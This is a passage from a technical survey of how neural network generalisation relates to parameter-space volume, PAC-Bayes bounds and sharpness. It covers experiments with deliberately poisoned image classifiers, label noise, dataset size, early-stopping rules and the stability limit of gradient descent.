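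With zero training error, the limit on the true error reaches 50% when the network takes about 10,000 bits to describe, one per training example. Tossing a coin would give the same error rate on two equally common classes, and sending the labels without a network would also take 10,000 bits. The theorem is thus informative only if the network takes fewer bits to describe than its training labels. Hinton and van Camp's paper opens with the same condition, that the weights should contain much less information than the training outputs.

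### From the neighbourhood back to the trained network

The theorem limits the average error of networks drawn from the neighbourhood, but researchers usually want to know the error of the one network that training produced, so the first premise has to connect them. For a KL neighbourhood with a threshold of 0.01 nats, Pinsker's inequality implies that the probability a network assigns to any class differs from the anchor's by at most about 7 percentage points, on average over the inputs used to measure the divergence. The premise is therefore reasonable on those inputs. It is less well supported for a loss neighbourhood, because two networks with low training loss can disagree about new inputs.

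Volume depends so steeply on the radius that almost all of the neighbourhood's volume is close to its boundary. Even for Scherlis and Belrose's network with 4,810 parameters, shrinking the neighbourhood by 1% in every direction would leave about one part in 10^21 of its volume. A random member of the neighbourhood therefore differs from the anchor by about as much as the threshold allows. Raising the threshold enlarges the volume and lowers the penalty in the bound, but the bound then covers networks that resemble the trained one less.

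Dziugaite and Roy do not close this gap. Their results apply to a randomised network, which draws new weights from Q for every prediction, and they suggest that a guarantee for a single network may require more structure.

### The initialisation distribution as a code

Wilson's reply to Zhang and colleagues' random-label experiments relied on a code fixed before anyone saw the data. The initialisation distribution is such a code, so the second premise is sound, but the code may be very inefficient. At the estimated 39 bits per weight, it would take about 150 megabytes to specify the neighbourhood of Pythia 31M, while storing one exact network at the ordinary 32 bits per weight takes 124 megabytes.

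A rough calculation, which treats the weights as if they were separate, shows how far the weights would have to move, or how precise they would have to be, to account for this cost. Suppose that a weight's initial distribution has standard deviation σ, that training moved it to k standard deviations from zero, and that it has to be specified to within an interval of width d. This takes about

log₂(2.5σ/d) + 0.72k² bits.

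Specifying a weight near zero to an interval of σ/100 takes 8 bits. To reach 39 bits, the weight would have to lie about 6.5 standard deviations from zero, or the interval would have to be around five trillionths of σ. A 32-bit number cannot record a typical weight that finely, so the true neighbourhood cannot be that narrow. Unless training has moved most weights very far from zero, the volume estimate must be far too small.

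Underestimating the volume makes the number of bits too high, so the bound is looser than necessary but still valid. However, an underestimate weakens the argument that a small volume means poor generalisation, because the true volume may not be small.

A different prior can reduce the penalty for moving the weights. Dziugaite and Roy centre theirs on the random weights from which training started, which is legitimate because those weights do not depend on the data. A weight then adds nothing to the penalty if training leaves it unchanged and the network performs just as well with it at any value the prior makes likely. Dziugaite and Roy also choose the width of the prior after training, from a list fixed beforehand, which adds a small extra penalty.

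Local volume also excludes equivalent copies of the network elsewhere in parameter space. Dziugaite and Roy point out that large networks have many symmetries that a bound could exploit. For instance, a hidden layer's 600 units can be arranged in 600! orders without changing the function. Each order gives a copy of the neighbourhood with the same probability under the initialisation distribution. If the copies do not overlap, a code that accepted any of them would save about 4,700 bits. This saving is negligible for Pythia, but would be significant for a network with a total budget of 10,000 bits.

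Codes that avoid describing the weights compress the data much better. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, found that variational codes, whose length includes a KL term for a distribution over weights, compress training data surprisingly poorly, while prequential codes compress it very well. In a prequential code, the sender transmits the labels in blocks. After each block, sender and receiver both train the same network on all the labels so far and use it to code the next block, so the sender never has to transmit the weights.

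In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) define the regret as the length of this code minus the final network's total training loss. They prove that, under a condition they cannot check directly, the expected regret is at least the expected description length of the trained weights. The prior in this result is the distribution of weights that training produces as the labels vary, not the initialisation distribution. Across 540 image networks trained on CIFAR-10, the regret had a correlation of 0.92 with the generalisation gap in loss, compared with 0.25 for an estimate of the information in the weights.

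This supports the description-length argument less than it seems to. The network encodes each block of data before training on it, so the code length is a sum of losses on unseen examples, much like a series of validation scores. One would expect this sum, minus the training loss, to track the generalisation gap. Yang and colleagues also derive a bound on test error from the regret, but the bound includes the code length needed to specify which examples were in the training set. By their formula, that term alone makes the bound loose enough to allow an error on every test example.

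### Bounds for real networks

A bound is vacuous if it permits performance no better than guessing. Bounds for networks with more parameters than data were generally vacuous until Dziugaite and Roy computed the first exceptions in 2017. They trained fully connected networks with 326,000 to 2.4 million parameters on 55,000 handwritten digits to separate 0–4 from 5–9. Starting from the trained weights, they adjusted the means and variances of a Gaussian posterior, with a separate variance for each weight, to minimise the PAC-Bayes bound. Their bounds on the error ranged from 16% to 22%, while the measured error was about 3%.

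The strength of these bounds does come from volume. The posterior can spread widely along weights that hardly matter, which keeps its KL divergence from the prior low. For a network with one hidden layer of 600 units, the divergence was 5,144 nats, or 0.016 bits per weight. When Dziugaite and Roy trained the same architecture on random labels, it was 201,131 nats, 39 times as much, and the bound was vacuous. The measure therefore meets Zhang and colleagues' minimum requirement of distinguishing a network trained on real labels from one trained on random labels.

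Bounds for language models came later and rely on compression. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, trained networks with the architecture of GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters. They kept the random starting weights fixed and trained only a much shorter list of numbers. A fixed random matrix and a set of low-rank matrix products (a technique called LoRA) expand this list into changes to the full weights, a combination they call SubLoRA. They then rounded the numbers to a few levels and compressed the list. The starting weights and the random matrix are known in advance, so only the compressed list and a few settings count towards the description. The theorem applies the counting argument to a single network and does not use the size of the low-loss region around it.

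Text caused two further difficulties. The loss on a token has no upper limit, so they mixed the network's predictions with a uniform distribution over the vocabulary, which caps the loss. They treated whole documents as the independent examples because tokens in the same document depend on one another. The table compares their bounds with the loss they measured on held-out text. Guessing uniformly at random gives a loss of 15.62 bits per token.

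| How the network was trained | Upper bound, bits per token | Measured on held-out text |
|---|---|---|
| SubLoRA | 12.12 | 10.53 |
| LoRA only | 13.09 | 11.21 |
| Random matrix only | 14.59 | 13.85 |
| All weights, in the ordinary way | 70.76 | 4.35 |

The SubLoRA network has the best guarantee, but it often produces ungrammatical text. Lotfi and colleagues also report that bounds improve with size. Their four larger networks, of up to 849 million parameters, have bounds between 11.95 and 12.10 bits, all only slightly better than the smallest network's. But the improvement does not grow steadily with size, and the smallest network has the best bound for how often the correct token is among the network's top 100 guesses. Lotfi and colleagues tuned the larger networks less thoroughly, so the comparison may understate the benefit of size.

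A year later, Lotfi, Kuang and Amos (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, replaced documents with tokens as the unit of data. Tokens in a document depend on one another, so they used martingales, a tool from probability theory that can handle this dependence. A dataset has far more tokens than documents, and the penalty in such a bound shrinks as the number of examples grows, so the networks needed much less compression. The bounds were non-vacuous for models as large as LLaMA2-70B, a 70-billion-parameter model that writes good text. They again relied on compression, through structured weight matrices and rounding after training.

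### Why the bound works in only one direction

These results all give upper bounds on the error. A small volume, or a long description, raises the bound, but the actual error can be anywhere below it. The ordinary GPT-2 network in the table has by far the worst bound but performs by far the best. In Dziugaite and Roy's experiments on real labels, the network with the lowest KL divergence had a test error of 1.8%, while one with a KL divergence about 50% higher had a test error of 1.3%.

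Rescaling a network's weights can reduce the volume without changing its predictions. In two successive ReLU layers, multiplying the first layer's weights and biases by a positive factor and dividing the second layer's weights by the same factor leaves the function, and so the generalisation gap, unchanged. But a large enough factor moves the first layer's weights so far from zero that the neighbourhood has almost no probability under the initialisation distribution.

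The theorem does limit the volume of a network that has overfitted badly. For example, a network that has memorised random labels for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 has a training error of zero and a test error of 90%. If the other networks in its neighbourhood have the same error rates, the first form of the bound puts the neighbourhood's probability at no more than about 2^(−166,000). The labels contain about 166,000 bits of information, which matches the exponent, as one would expect if the network has to store them.

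A volume above this ceiling would rule out such complete memorisation, but published estimates are far below it. Scherlis and Belrose estimate the volumes of image networks trained on CIFAR-10 as probabilities of 1 in a number with a million digits or more, equivalent to at least 3 million bits. This holds for both the network that generalises well and the poisoned network, which they trained to do badly on extra examples. At these volumes the PAC-Bayes bound is vacuous for both networks, so only experiments can establish any difference between them.

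## How volume changes with training, wrong labels and more data

Researchers have tested the link between volume and overfitting by following single networks through training, comparing networks that fit the same data but generalise differently, and comparing networks trained on different amounts of data. Smaller volume goes with worse generalisation in some of these comparisons and much better generalisation in others.

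### Volume over the course of training

Scherlis and Belrose estimated the KL volume of Pythia 31M at checkpoints saved during training. They used each checkpoint as its own anchor, so each estimate measures how much of parameter space gives models that behave like that checkpoint. The volume dropped rapidly at the start of training and then fell smoothly and roughly exponentially, shrinking by about the same factor over equal stretches of training. The correction based on Adam's second moments raised the estimates modestly throughout, but the corrected and uncorrected curves ran parallel, so the correction did not create the trend.

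They had predicted this fall. A newly initialised language model gives similar probabilities for the next token whatever the text, and so do most other random initialisations. As the model learns more about language, fewer parameter settings reproduce its behaviour, and the model takes more bits to describe. They also allowed for temporary rises in volume when a network consolidates what it has learned, because researchers had seen such reversals in the local learning coefficient. The Pythia curve shows only a smooth decline.

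Volume does not depend on training loss alone. Fan and colleagues trained small networks on MNIST, a collection of 60,000 handwritten digits, for up to 5,000 epochs (passes through the training data). The extra epochs changed the volume only slightly and test accuracy hardly at all. They also trained networks on arithmetic modulo 97, where the answer is the remainder after division by 97. In these networks, training loss hardly moved between epochs 500 and 5,000, but the volume shrank substantially while test accuracy rose, a case of grokking.

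Volume fell in both Pythia and the arithmetic networks while they were learning something useful. Testing whether overfitting separately affects volume therefore requires comparing networks that fit their training data equally well.

### Networks trained to generalise badly

Pairs of networks with the same training loss and very different test losses rarely arise by accident. Huang and colleagues trained an image network on CIFAR-10 with 13 optimisation methods, two of which do not use gradients, and every one generalised far better than a linear model of comparable size. They therefore produced bad networks deliberately, by adding a second term to the loss:

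L(θ) = (1 − β) · average of −log p over the training set + β · average of −log(1 − p) over the poison set,

where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label, and β is the fraction of each batch that comes from the poison set. The first term is the ordinary training loss. The second is small when the network gets the poison examples wrong: a probability of 0.9 for the correct label costs 2.30 nats, and a probability of 0.01 costs only 0.01. The poison examples come from the same distribution as the training examples, so no general feature of the images distinguishes the two sets. A network can make both terms small only by memorising which images belong to which set, and a large enough network can do this.

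Their main test used SVHN, a set of house-number photographs with 531,000 extra images suitable for poisoning. They trained two networks from the same starting weights with the same settings apart from β. Both classified every training image correctly, but the ordinary network had a test accuracy of 97.1% and the poisoned one 28.2%. They varied β to produce networks with a range of test accuracies and estimated the loss volume of each. Networks with lower test accuracy had smaller volumes, and the volumes of those that generalised well were at least 10,000 orders of magnitude larger than the volumes of those that generalised badly.

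A modest difference in shape is enough to produce that ratio. In a network with about 270,000 parameters, the size of the one Huang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, radii only 9% longer would multiply the volume by 10^10,000. The comparison is therefore sensitive to any systematic error in the radii, although they also found clear differences in sharpness when they plotted the loss around each network.

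Bad solutions are also easy to reach. On a toy task with two interleaved spirals (the "swiss roll"), Huang and colleagues saved the network after every tenth epoch of ordinary training, then trained each saved copy with the poisoned loss. Each copy became a nearby network with nearly perfect training accuracy but a test accuracy below 53%, where guessing gives 50%. Ordinary training passed near all of these networks but ended at one with 98.5% test accuracy.

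They explain the difference in volume by how far the training points lie from the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. A small change to the weights shifts this boundary. In the network that generalised, the boundary ran far from the training points, so a small shift left their predicted classes unchanged. In the poisoned network, nearly every training point lay close to the boundary, and many were in small regions of their own class surrounded by the other, so almost any shift misclassified some points and raised the loss.

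The same explanation implies that ordinary training should fail when the correct boundary has to run close to the data. Huang and colleagues built such a task from rings of red and blue points. When the gap between the inner rings was wide, the network found the correct circular boundary. When they narrowed the gap, the network's boundary enclosed small groups of red points and stayed away from the more numerous blue ones. The correct solution to that task has a small volume, so a small volume does not show that a network is wrong.

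### The clean and poisoned ConvNeXt networks

Scherlis and Belrose repeated the poisoning experiment with KL volume. They trained a version of ConvNeXt V2 Atto, a convolutional network with 3.4 million parameters, on CIFAR-10 with and without a poison set. At the end of training the poisoned network had the smaller volume, with or without the Adam correction. They measured the KL divergence on 1,024 held-out images that did not include the poison examples, so the difference can be detected without access to the poison set. The uncorrected comparison would be weak evidence alone, because a single direction dominates the estimate for the clean network, which has the larger volume.

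For much of training, the poisoned network had a larger volume than the clean network, even though its losses were worse on the training, validation and poison sets. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that the poison term at first only slowed the network's learning, and a network that has learned less has lost less volume. Around step 30,000, the poisoned network's validation and poison losses diverged sharply, a sign that it was memorising individual images. At about the same time, its volume fell below that of the clean network.

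So before step 30,000, the network with the larger volume was the worse one. This is consistent with Scherlis and Belrose's prediction, which covers only trained networks with low training loss. But someone who compared two volumes without checking the training losses could easily pick the worse network.

In an appendix, Scherlis and Belrose measured the KL divergence on the clean part of the training data, where they describe the behaviour of the two networks as indistinguishable. The poisoned network again had the smaller volume, meaning that its outputs on those images changed sooner when the weights moved. Scherlis and Belrose regard this as the best test of their estimator as a practical tool, since it requires neither held-out data nor any knowledge of the poison.

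The experiment compares only one network of each kind, so it does not show how much the volume varies between training runs. Large weights also lower a network's probability under the initialisation distribution. If memorising the poison set enlarged the weights, some of the difference in volume reflects where the network ended up rather than how quickly its behaviour changes around that point. Poisoning is also an unusual way to overfit, because the poisoned network had to fit a second set of examples that the clean one never saw. Fitting that extra information would probably reduce its volume whether or not it harmed the predictions.

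### Wrong labels

Fan and colleagues tested a case closer to ordinary label noise. They added mislabelled examples to 6,000 digits from MNIST or 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, trained networks on the mixture, and measured the loss volume on the correctly labelled examples alone. These networks usually had much smaller volumes than networks trained only on the correct examples. The difference was noticeable even when the wrong labels amounted to about 3% of the original set. It did not appear in some CIFAR-10 runs with few wrong labels, which Fan and colleagues attribute to their networks' low accuracy on that task and to numerical error.

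Curvature follows a similar pattern. In *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models*, Taleghani, Mohammadi and Marchetti (2026) trained networks on CIFAR-10 with 0%, 10%, 20% or 40% of the labels randomly corrupted. Their measure, which combines the trace of the final layer's Hessian with the size of that layer's weights, rose with the proportion of corrupted labels.

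Fan and colleagues compare their poisoning experiments with their experiments on dataset size, and conclude that a small number of wrong labels reduces volume significantly more than the same number of right ones. If so, the fall in volume is not just an effect of fitting more examples. This is plausible under the description-length argument, because a network that already recognises most sevens needs little extra information to label another seven correctly, but has to store a specific exception to label one a two. However, the comparison is across separate experiments, and the paper gives no figure for the difference.

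### Networks trained on more data

For their experiments on dataset size, Fan and colleagues trained one set of networks on a small sample and others on the same sample plus more correctly labelled examples. They measured every network's loss volume using only the small sample. The MNIST training samples ranged from 60 digits, or 0.1% of the collection, to all 60,000.

On the 60 digits, the networks trained on those digits alone had by far the largest volume but a test accuracy of 67.5%, while the networks trained on the full collection had a much smaller volume and a test accuracy of 97.7%. On CIFAR-10, fully connected networks trained on 50 images had a large volume on those images and an accuracy of 19.7%, while networks trained on all 50,000 had a much smaller volume and an accuracy of 52.8%. On MNIST, the mean and shortest radii were also longer around the networks trained on less data,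 so the result does not depend on a few exceptional directions.

A network that fits 60 training digits perfectly but misclassifies a third of new ones has overfitted, yet it has a larger volume than a network trained on more digits. Fan and colleagues present this as a counterexample to the hypothesis that solutions generalise better if their loss changes little under perturbation (the flat minima hypothesis). In their account, many regions of parameter space fit 60 digits, and training tends to end in one of the largest. Adding more digits rules those regions out, so training has to find a region that fits all the data. Such regions are small even when measured on the original 60 digits. Training on only those 60 therefore has almost no chance of reaching a good solution, although one exists.

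The PAC-Bayes bound is compatible with this result because it divides the description length by the number of training examples. A network that fits 60,000 digits can take roughly 1,000 times as many bits to describe as one that fits 60 and still have about the same guarantee. Volume measured on a fixed sample of 60 omits this division, so the better network scores worse because it was trained on more data.

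A network's volume also depends on the examples used to measure it. Almost every network's volume shrank as Fan and colleagues enlarged the measurement set. When they added examples that a network had not trained on, its volume shrank rapidly and often disappeared, because its average loss rose above the threshold even at the anchor. This happened to networks with both large and small volumes, and Fan and colleagues conclude that volume alone cannot reliably predict generalisation. They saw the opposite trend only in a special case they constructed. They trained a network on a set in which some classes were much more common than others, and its volume was larger on the full unbalanced set than on a smaller balanced one. Volume can grow in this way because adding examples that the network handles well can lower its average loss.

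### A power law between radius and dataset size

Fan and colleagues also measured each network on the whole of its own training set. On the image tasks, the results followed a regular pattern over three orders of magnitude in dataset size. The largest radius among the sampled directions dominates the volume estimate, so log V is approximately N log r_max plus a constant, where N is the number of parameters. The pattern is

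r_max ∝ D^α,

where D is the number of training examples and α is a negative exponent. The volume itself is then proportional to D^(αN). For their standard MNIST network, which has about 235,000 parameters, α is −0.1835. Ten times as much data shortens the largest radius by about a third and reduces the volume by some 43,000 orders of magnitude.

| Data and network | Exponent α | Largest radius after a tenfold increase in data | Test accuracy with 0.1% / 100% of the data |
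|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | −0.1835 | 66% | 67.5% / 97.7% |
| MNIST, fully connected, one more layer | −0.1804 | 66% | 66.7% / 97.6% |
| MNIST, fully connected, trained with SGD | −0.1447 | 72% | 68.1% / 97.9% |
| MNIST, convolutional | −0.0853 | 82% | 70.5% / 99.1% |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | −0.3394 | 46% | 19.7% / 52.8% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | −0.2339 | 58% | 23.0% / 75.5% |
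| Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing), fully connected | −0.3747 | 42% | 63.9% / 88.2% |

On a given dataset, the networks that generalise better tend to have exponents closer to zero. The convolutional networks do best on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, and their volumes shrink most slowly. Fan and colleagues suggest that when a network generalises well from a small sample, the loss on that sample already resembles the loss on the whole distribution, so adding data changes the loss less.

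The exponents mean little in isolation, because a change in the method of measurement can affect them as much as a change of architecture. Lowering the loss threshold from 0.1 to 0.01 moved the MNIST exponent from −0.18 to −0.26. When Fan and colleagues stopped scaling the random directions to the size of the weights in each layer, it moved to −0.086, almost exactly the value for the convolutional network. They also report a similar power law for SVHN, but the published figures for it are identical to those for Fashion MNIST, including the test accuracies, which is probably a copying error.

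The pattern does not hold for the swiss roll or modular arithmetic. With enough data, networks trained on these tasks sometimes had smaller volumes than networks trained on still more data, even when volume was measured on the smaller dataset. There was no sign of a power law, and volumes varied about as much between random seeds as between dataset sizes. Fan and colleagues suggest that many small regions with similar behaviour may together fill more space than one large region, in which case training would tend to end in one of the small ones.

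Estimates around single anchors cannot test this suggestion, because they do not show how many such regions exist. The counting method of Pakman and colleagues measures total volume across parameter space, but they applied it to pictures of digits and clothing, with at most 600 training examples, and not to either of the tasks where the pattern fails.

### Comparisons on the same training data

Volume and accuracy rise together more often when the training data stay the same. Fan and colleagues trained networks on a fixed number of MNIST digits with different batch sizes, using ten seeds for each. Small batches led to larger volumes and better test accuracy. They also tested sharpness-aware minimisation, which reduces the highest loss near the current weights instead of the loss at the weights themselves. It led to larger volumes and modestly higher test accuracy than AdamW, the variant of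 Adam they used elsewhere. The gain in accuracy was greatest on the swiss roll with little data.

The relationship between volume and test accuracy is much noisier among networks that differ only in their starting weights. Fan and colleagues trained 50 networks on each of four fixed datasets: 1,000 and 11,000 MNIST digits, and 50 and 800 swiss-roll points. How closely volume tracked accuracy depended on the task and the amount of data. They conclude that volume matters most when a dataset is large enough to represent the true distribution but small enough that accuracy still varies between networks.

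Changing the optimiser can reverse the usual pattern, in which networks with larger volumes generalise better. On MNIST, networks trained with SGD generally had smaller volumes than those trained with AdamW but slightly higher test accuracy (97.9% against 97.7%). This is only a mild exception, because the difference in accuracy is small.

Taleghani and colleagues found both patterns in one experiment on data augmentation, which gives a network more varied examples to fit, much as a larger dataset does. They trained 20 networks on CIFAR-10 without augmentation and 20 with each of three kinds. Within each group, networks with higher curvature tended to have a larger generalisation gap, with rank correlations between 0.58 and 0.73. The order was reversed between groups, where the networks trained without augmentation had both the lowest average curvature score (2.51) and the lowest test accuracy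 (73.5%). The other three groups had average scores between 4.33 and 5.04 and accuracies between 80.6% and 82.2%.

Volume can therefore help to rank, though imperfectly, networks that have trained on the same data and reached a similar training loss. It cannot be used this way to compare networks trained on different data, or the same network at different points in training, because the network with the smaller volume may have learned more. A fall in volume is a sign of learning, and other evidence is needed to show that what the network learned does not carry over to new data.

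### What a stopping rule would need

A stopping rule has to identify when further training does harm, using only measurements of one network during training. A fixed threshold on volume would not work, because the right threshold depends on the architecture, the amount of data, the cost function and ε. Stopping when volume starts to fall would have ended Pythia's training almost immediately.

In the ConvNeXt experiment, the poisoned network's volume became suspicious around step 30,000 because it dropped below that of a clean network trained on the same images. This suggests judging a network's volume by comparing it with another network's. In practice, somebody who already had a clean network would not need to detect the poisoned one. One could instead train several networks with different settings to the same training loss and keep the one with the largest volume. This would be a way to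 choose between finished networks, but it would not show when to stop training them.

A more promising reference is the improvement in fit that the lost volume pays for. According to the minimum description length principle, training should stop when an additional bit spent on describing the weights saves less than one bit on describing the data. Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams (2015), in *Early Stopping is Nonparametric Variational Inference*, built a rule of this kind around a different volume. They imagine a cloud of networks that start from all possible random initialisations and follow the same training procedure. As training proceeds, the cloud contracts. Its entropy, which is the logarithm of its effective volume, changes at each step by the average of

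log |det(I − ηH)|,

where η is the step size, H is the Hessian of the total loss and I is the identity matrix. They add this entropy to a measure of how well the networks fit the data. The sum is a lower bound on the marginal likelihood, the probability that the model gives to the data when averaged over the prior distribution of its weights. Training should stop when the sum reaches its maximum.

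A model with one weight shows why there is a maximum. Suppose the weight's initial distribution is 100 times as wide as the range of values that fit the data, and each step of gradient descent brings the weight 10% closer to its best value. After 44 steps, the distribution has shrunk to about 1% of its original width, which matches that range. Until then, the improvement in fit outweighs the lost entropy. Afterwards, the fit can hardly improve, but the distribution keeps shrinking by 10% at every step, so the sum of fit and entropy falls.

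When the step size is small, one or two products of the Hessian with a random vector are enough to estimate the change in entropy, without computing the full Hessian. The computation required grows only in proportion to the number of parameters. Maclaurin and colleagues trained a network with 100 hidden units and no regularisation on a set of Boston house prices until it overfitted. The bound, computed from training data alone, peaked at about the same number of steps as the network's performance on test data.

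The same bound was a poor guide to network size. On MNIST it fell once a network had more than 30 hidden units, but test performance was best with 300. Maclaurin and colleagues suspect that the bound penalises the network for narrowing down parameters that matter early in training but not later. They also note that the entropy falls indefinitely as the parameters converge, although there is usually a limit to how much a network can overfit. They thought the method would need further work to be more practical than a validation set. It is also difficult to extend to optimisers with momentum, such as Adam.

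Present estimates of local volume are too imprecise for the same calculation. On the published figures, describing either ConvNeXt network takes far more bits than sending the CIFAR-10 labels without one, so under the rule neither network would be worth training. Language models have the opposite problem. Pythia's estimated volume corresponds to 1.2 billion bits. If the model saves 10 bits per token compared with uniform guessing, it offsets those bits after 120 million tokens, and language models usually train on far more. Minimising the total number of bits would therefore probably mean training for as long as the training loss fell appreciably.

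Another option is to stop training when a measure of the network levels off. *Neural Persistence* (2018) describes a rule that ends training when a complexity measure, based on the topology of the network's weights, has not risen by more than a set amount for a given number of epochs. In a comparison on Fashion MNIST, this rule stopped training under more combinations of settings than the equivalent rule for validation loss, but under some combinations it did so less often.

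Taleghani and colleagues tried the same idea with curvature. They planned to stop training once their measure had changed by less than 2% for ten epochs, but none of their 40 runs met this condition within the 100-epoch limit. The networks reached an average test accuracy of 81.6%, compared with 79.7% for runs that stopped when validation loss stopped improving, after 40 epochs on average. They credit the gain to flatter solutions, but since their rule never stopped a run, the result shows only that training for 100 epochs was better than stopping after about 40.

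Volume would also take a lot of computation to monitor, because each estimate needs many passes over the data, whereas a validation loss needs only one pass over the held-out examples. Other signals that use only training data need less computation. Mahsereci, Lassner and colleagues (2017), in *Early Stopping without a Validation Set*, base their stopping rule on local statistics of the gradients that training already computes, and report that it is workable for least-squares regression, logistic regression and neural networks.

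## Sharpness: its definitions and its course during training

Estimating a volume requires finding the edge of a region. Sharpness depends only on how the loss rises close to the anchor, so it takes less computation to measure and is easier to track during training. Researchers measure it with several formulas, which sometimes rank the same two networks differently.

### Curvature and increases in loss

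Two measures of sharpness are the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian H and its trace, which is the sum of all its eigenvalues λᵢ. Two others are the rise in loss at the worst point within a radius ρ of the trained weights and the average rise when random noise is added to them.

| Measure | Formula | Value if the loss is quadratic |
|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue | λ_max(H) | λ_max |
| Trace | tr H = Σᵢ λᵢ | tr H |
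| Worst-case increase | Maximum of L(θ + δ) − L(θ) over all δ of length at most ρ | ½ρ² λ_max |
| Average increase | Mean of L(θ + δ) − L(θ) over Gaussian noise δ with standard deviation σ per weight | ½σ² tr H |

For a quadratic loss, the worst step follows the steepest direction, so the worst-case increase depends only on the largest eigenvalue. Random noise spreads over all directions, so the average increase depends on the trace. A minimum with eigenvalues 10, 0 and 0 has a larger top eigenvalue than one with eigenvalues 4, 4 and 4, but a smaller trace.

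The difference can be extreme in large networks. Suppose a network has a million weights, with one eigenvalue of 200 and all the others 0.001. A step of length 0.1 raises the loss by 1 in the steepest direction, but by about 0.000006 in a random direction.

These measures don't require computing the full Hessian, H. Multiplying a vector by H takes about as much computation as a few gradients, and repeated multiplication finds the direction of greatest curvature. To estimate the trace, one can draw a vector v with random entries of +1 or −1 and calculate vᵀHv, which equals the trace on average.

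Curvature at a point can be a poor guide to the loss a short distance away. The loss 0.001 × (1 − cos 100w) has a curvature of 10 at w = 0. A quadratic with that curvature would reach 5 at w = 1, but this loss never exceeds 0.002. The loss w⁴ has the opposite problem, because its curvature at zero is zero although it reaches 1 at w = 1. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, therefore also use finite-scale versions of the trace and the largest eigenvalue. In their simplest form, with a chosen perturbation size σ, these are

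E[L(θ + σδ) − L(θ)] / σ², with δ a standard Gaussian vector, and

max over unit vectors v of [L(θ + σv) + L(θ − σv) − 2L(θ)] / σ².

As σ shrinks to zero, the first formula tends to half the trace and the second to the largest eigenvalue. The second formula uses points on both sides of θ so that any remaining slope cancels, which matters if training stopped short of a minimum. Cheng and colleagues also scale each perturbation to the size of the weight it changes, to answer an objection raised in 2017.

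### One function with many values of sharpness

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, showed that networks can compute exactly the same function and yet differ greatly in sharpness. The model w₁w₂x, which Fan and colleagues used to show that volume can be infinite, is enough to demonstrate this. With a single training example of input 1 and target 1, the loss is

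L = ½(w₁w₂ − 1)².

The loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)² has second derivatives w₂² with respect to w₁, w₁² with respect to w₂, and 2w₁w₂ − 1 for the mixed term. At a minimum, w₁w₂ = 1 and the Hessian has rows (w₂², 1) and (1, w₁²). Its determinant is zero, so one eigenvalue is zero and the other equals the trace, w₁² + w₂².

The weights (1, 1) therefore have a sharpness of 2, and the weights (10, 0.1) have a sharpness of about 100. Both give the output x for every input x, so they have the same loss on any test set. The worst-case increase in loss differs just as much. From (1, 1), the worst step of length 0.1 raises the loss by about 0.01. From (10, 0.1), adding 0.1 to the second weight doubles the product and raises the loss by 0.5.

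The layer rescaling that changes a ReLU network's volume also changes its sharpness. When we multiply one layer by α and divide the next by α, the first layer's diagonal block of the Hessian is divided by α² and the next layer's is multiplied by α². Dinh and colleagues prove that, in a network with one hidden layer, a suitable α can make the Hessian's largest eigenvalue arbitrarily large for any minimum where the Hessian is not zero.

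Gradient descent does not rescale layers arbitrarily, so sharpness could still distinguish between the networks that training produces. But sharpness alone cannot determine the generalisation gap, and comparing the sharpness of two networks is doubtful if their layers differ in scale. Dinh and colleagues suspect that the problem comes from the description-length argument for flat minima. A change of units alters the prior and the posterior in that argument in the same way, so the KL divergence between them does not change. Sharpness involves no prior, so it depends on the units.

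### Perturbations scaled to the weights

The usual repair is to perturb each weight in proportion to its size. In terms of curvature, this replaces the Hessian with

diag(|w|) · H · diag(|w|),

which multiplies the entry for each pair of weights by the sizes of both. Researchers call measures based on this matrix adaptive sharpness. For the model with two weights, every entry becomes 1 at any minimum with positive weights, so (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both have an adaptive sharpness of 2. The finite-scale versions agree as well, because changing each weight by 10% has the same effect on the product in both cases.

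An earlier repair, proposed by Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2019) in *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks*, multiplies the curvature of each layer by the squared length of its weight vector. They tested this measure on small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, whose layers they then rescaled by random factors between 5 and 25. The rescaling did not change the new measure, but the ordinary Hessian measures largely lost their correlation with the generalisation gap. The layer-level measure does change if one rescales a single neuron, multiplying its incoming weights and dividing its outgoing weights by the same factor. Petzka and colleagues also give a neuron-level version that this rescaling does not change.

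Cheng and colleagues point out that rescaling is only one way to change the weights without changing the function. Consider a linear model with two hidden units, whose output is (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂)x. The weights a = b = (1, 0) can be rotated to a = b = (0.71, 0.71), and both give the output x. The ordinary trace is 2 at both minima, but the adaptive trace is 2 at the first and 1 at the second. In this example, the correction for rescaling has made the measure depend on rotation, which the ordinary trace does not. Such rotations don't generally preserve the function of a ReLU layer, but they can preserve the function of an attention layer in a language model, which contains products of two matrices with no ReLU between them.

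Adaptive measures also leave out any weight that is exactly zero, however sensitive the loss is to it. A measure that gives the same value to equivalent networks is consistent, but it may still be unrelated to how well different networks generalise.

### The stability limit of gradient descent

During training, the largest eigenvalue has a special role because it determines whether gradient descent is stable. Take a single weight x with loss ½Sx², where S is the curvature. The slope is Sx, so a step of size η gives

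x_new = x − ηSx = (1 − ηS)x.

The weight approaches the minimum only if the factor 1 − ηS lies between −1 and 1, which requires S < 2/η. With η = 0.01, the limit is 200. At S = 150 the factor is −0.5, so each step overshoots the minimum but halves the distance to it. At S = 250 the factor is −1.5, and after ten steps the weight is about 58 times as far from the minimum as when it started.

On a quadratic loss with many weights, this rule applies separately along each eigenvector of the Hessian, so a single eigenvalue above 2/η is enough to make training diverge. Studies of training therefore usually define sharpness as the largest eigenvalue. Momentum, which adds part of the previous step to the next one, changes the limit. At η = 0.01 and a momentum coefficient of 0.9, the limit is 380 for Polyak's standard form and about 136 for Nesterov's variant.

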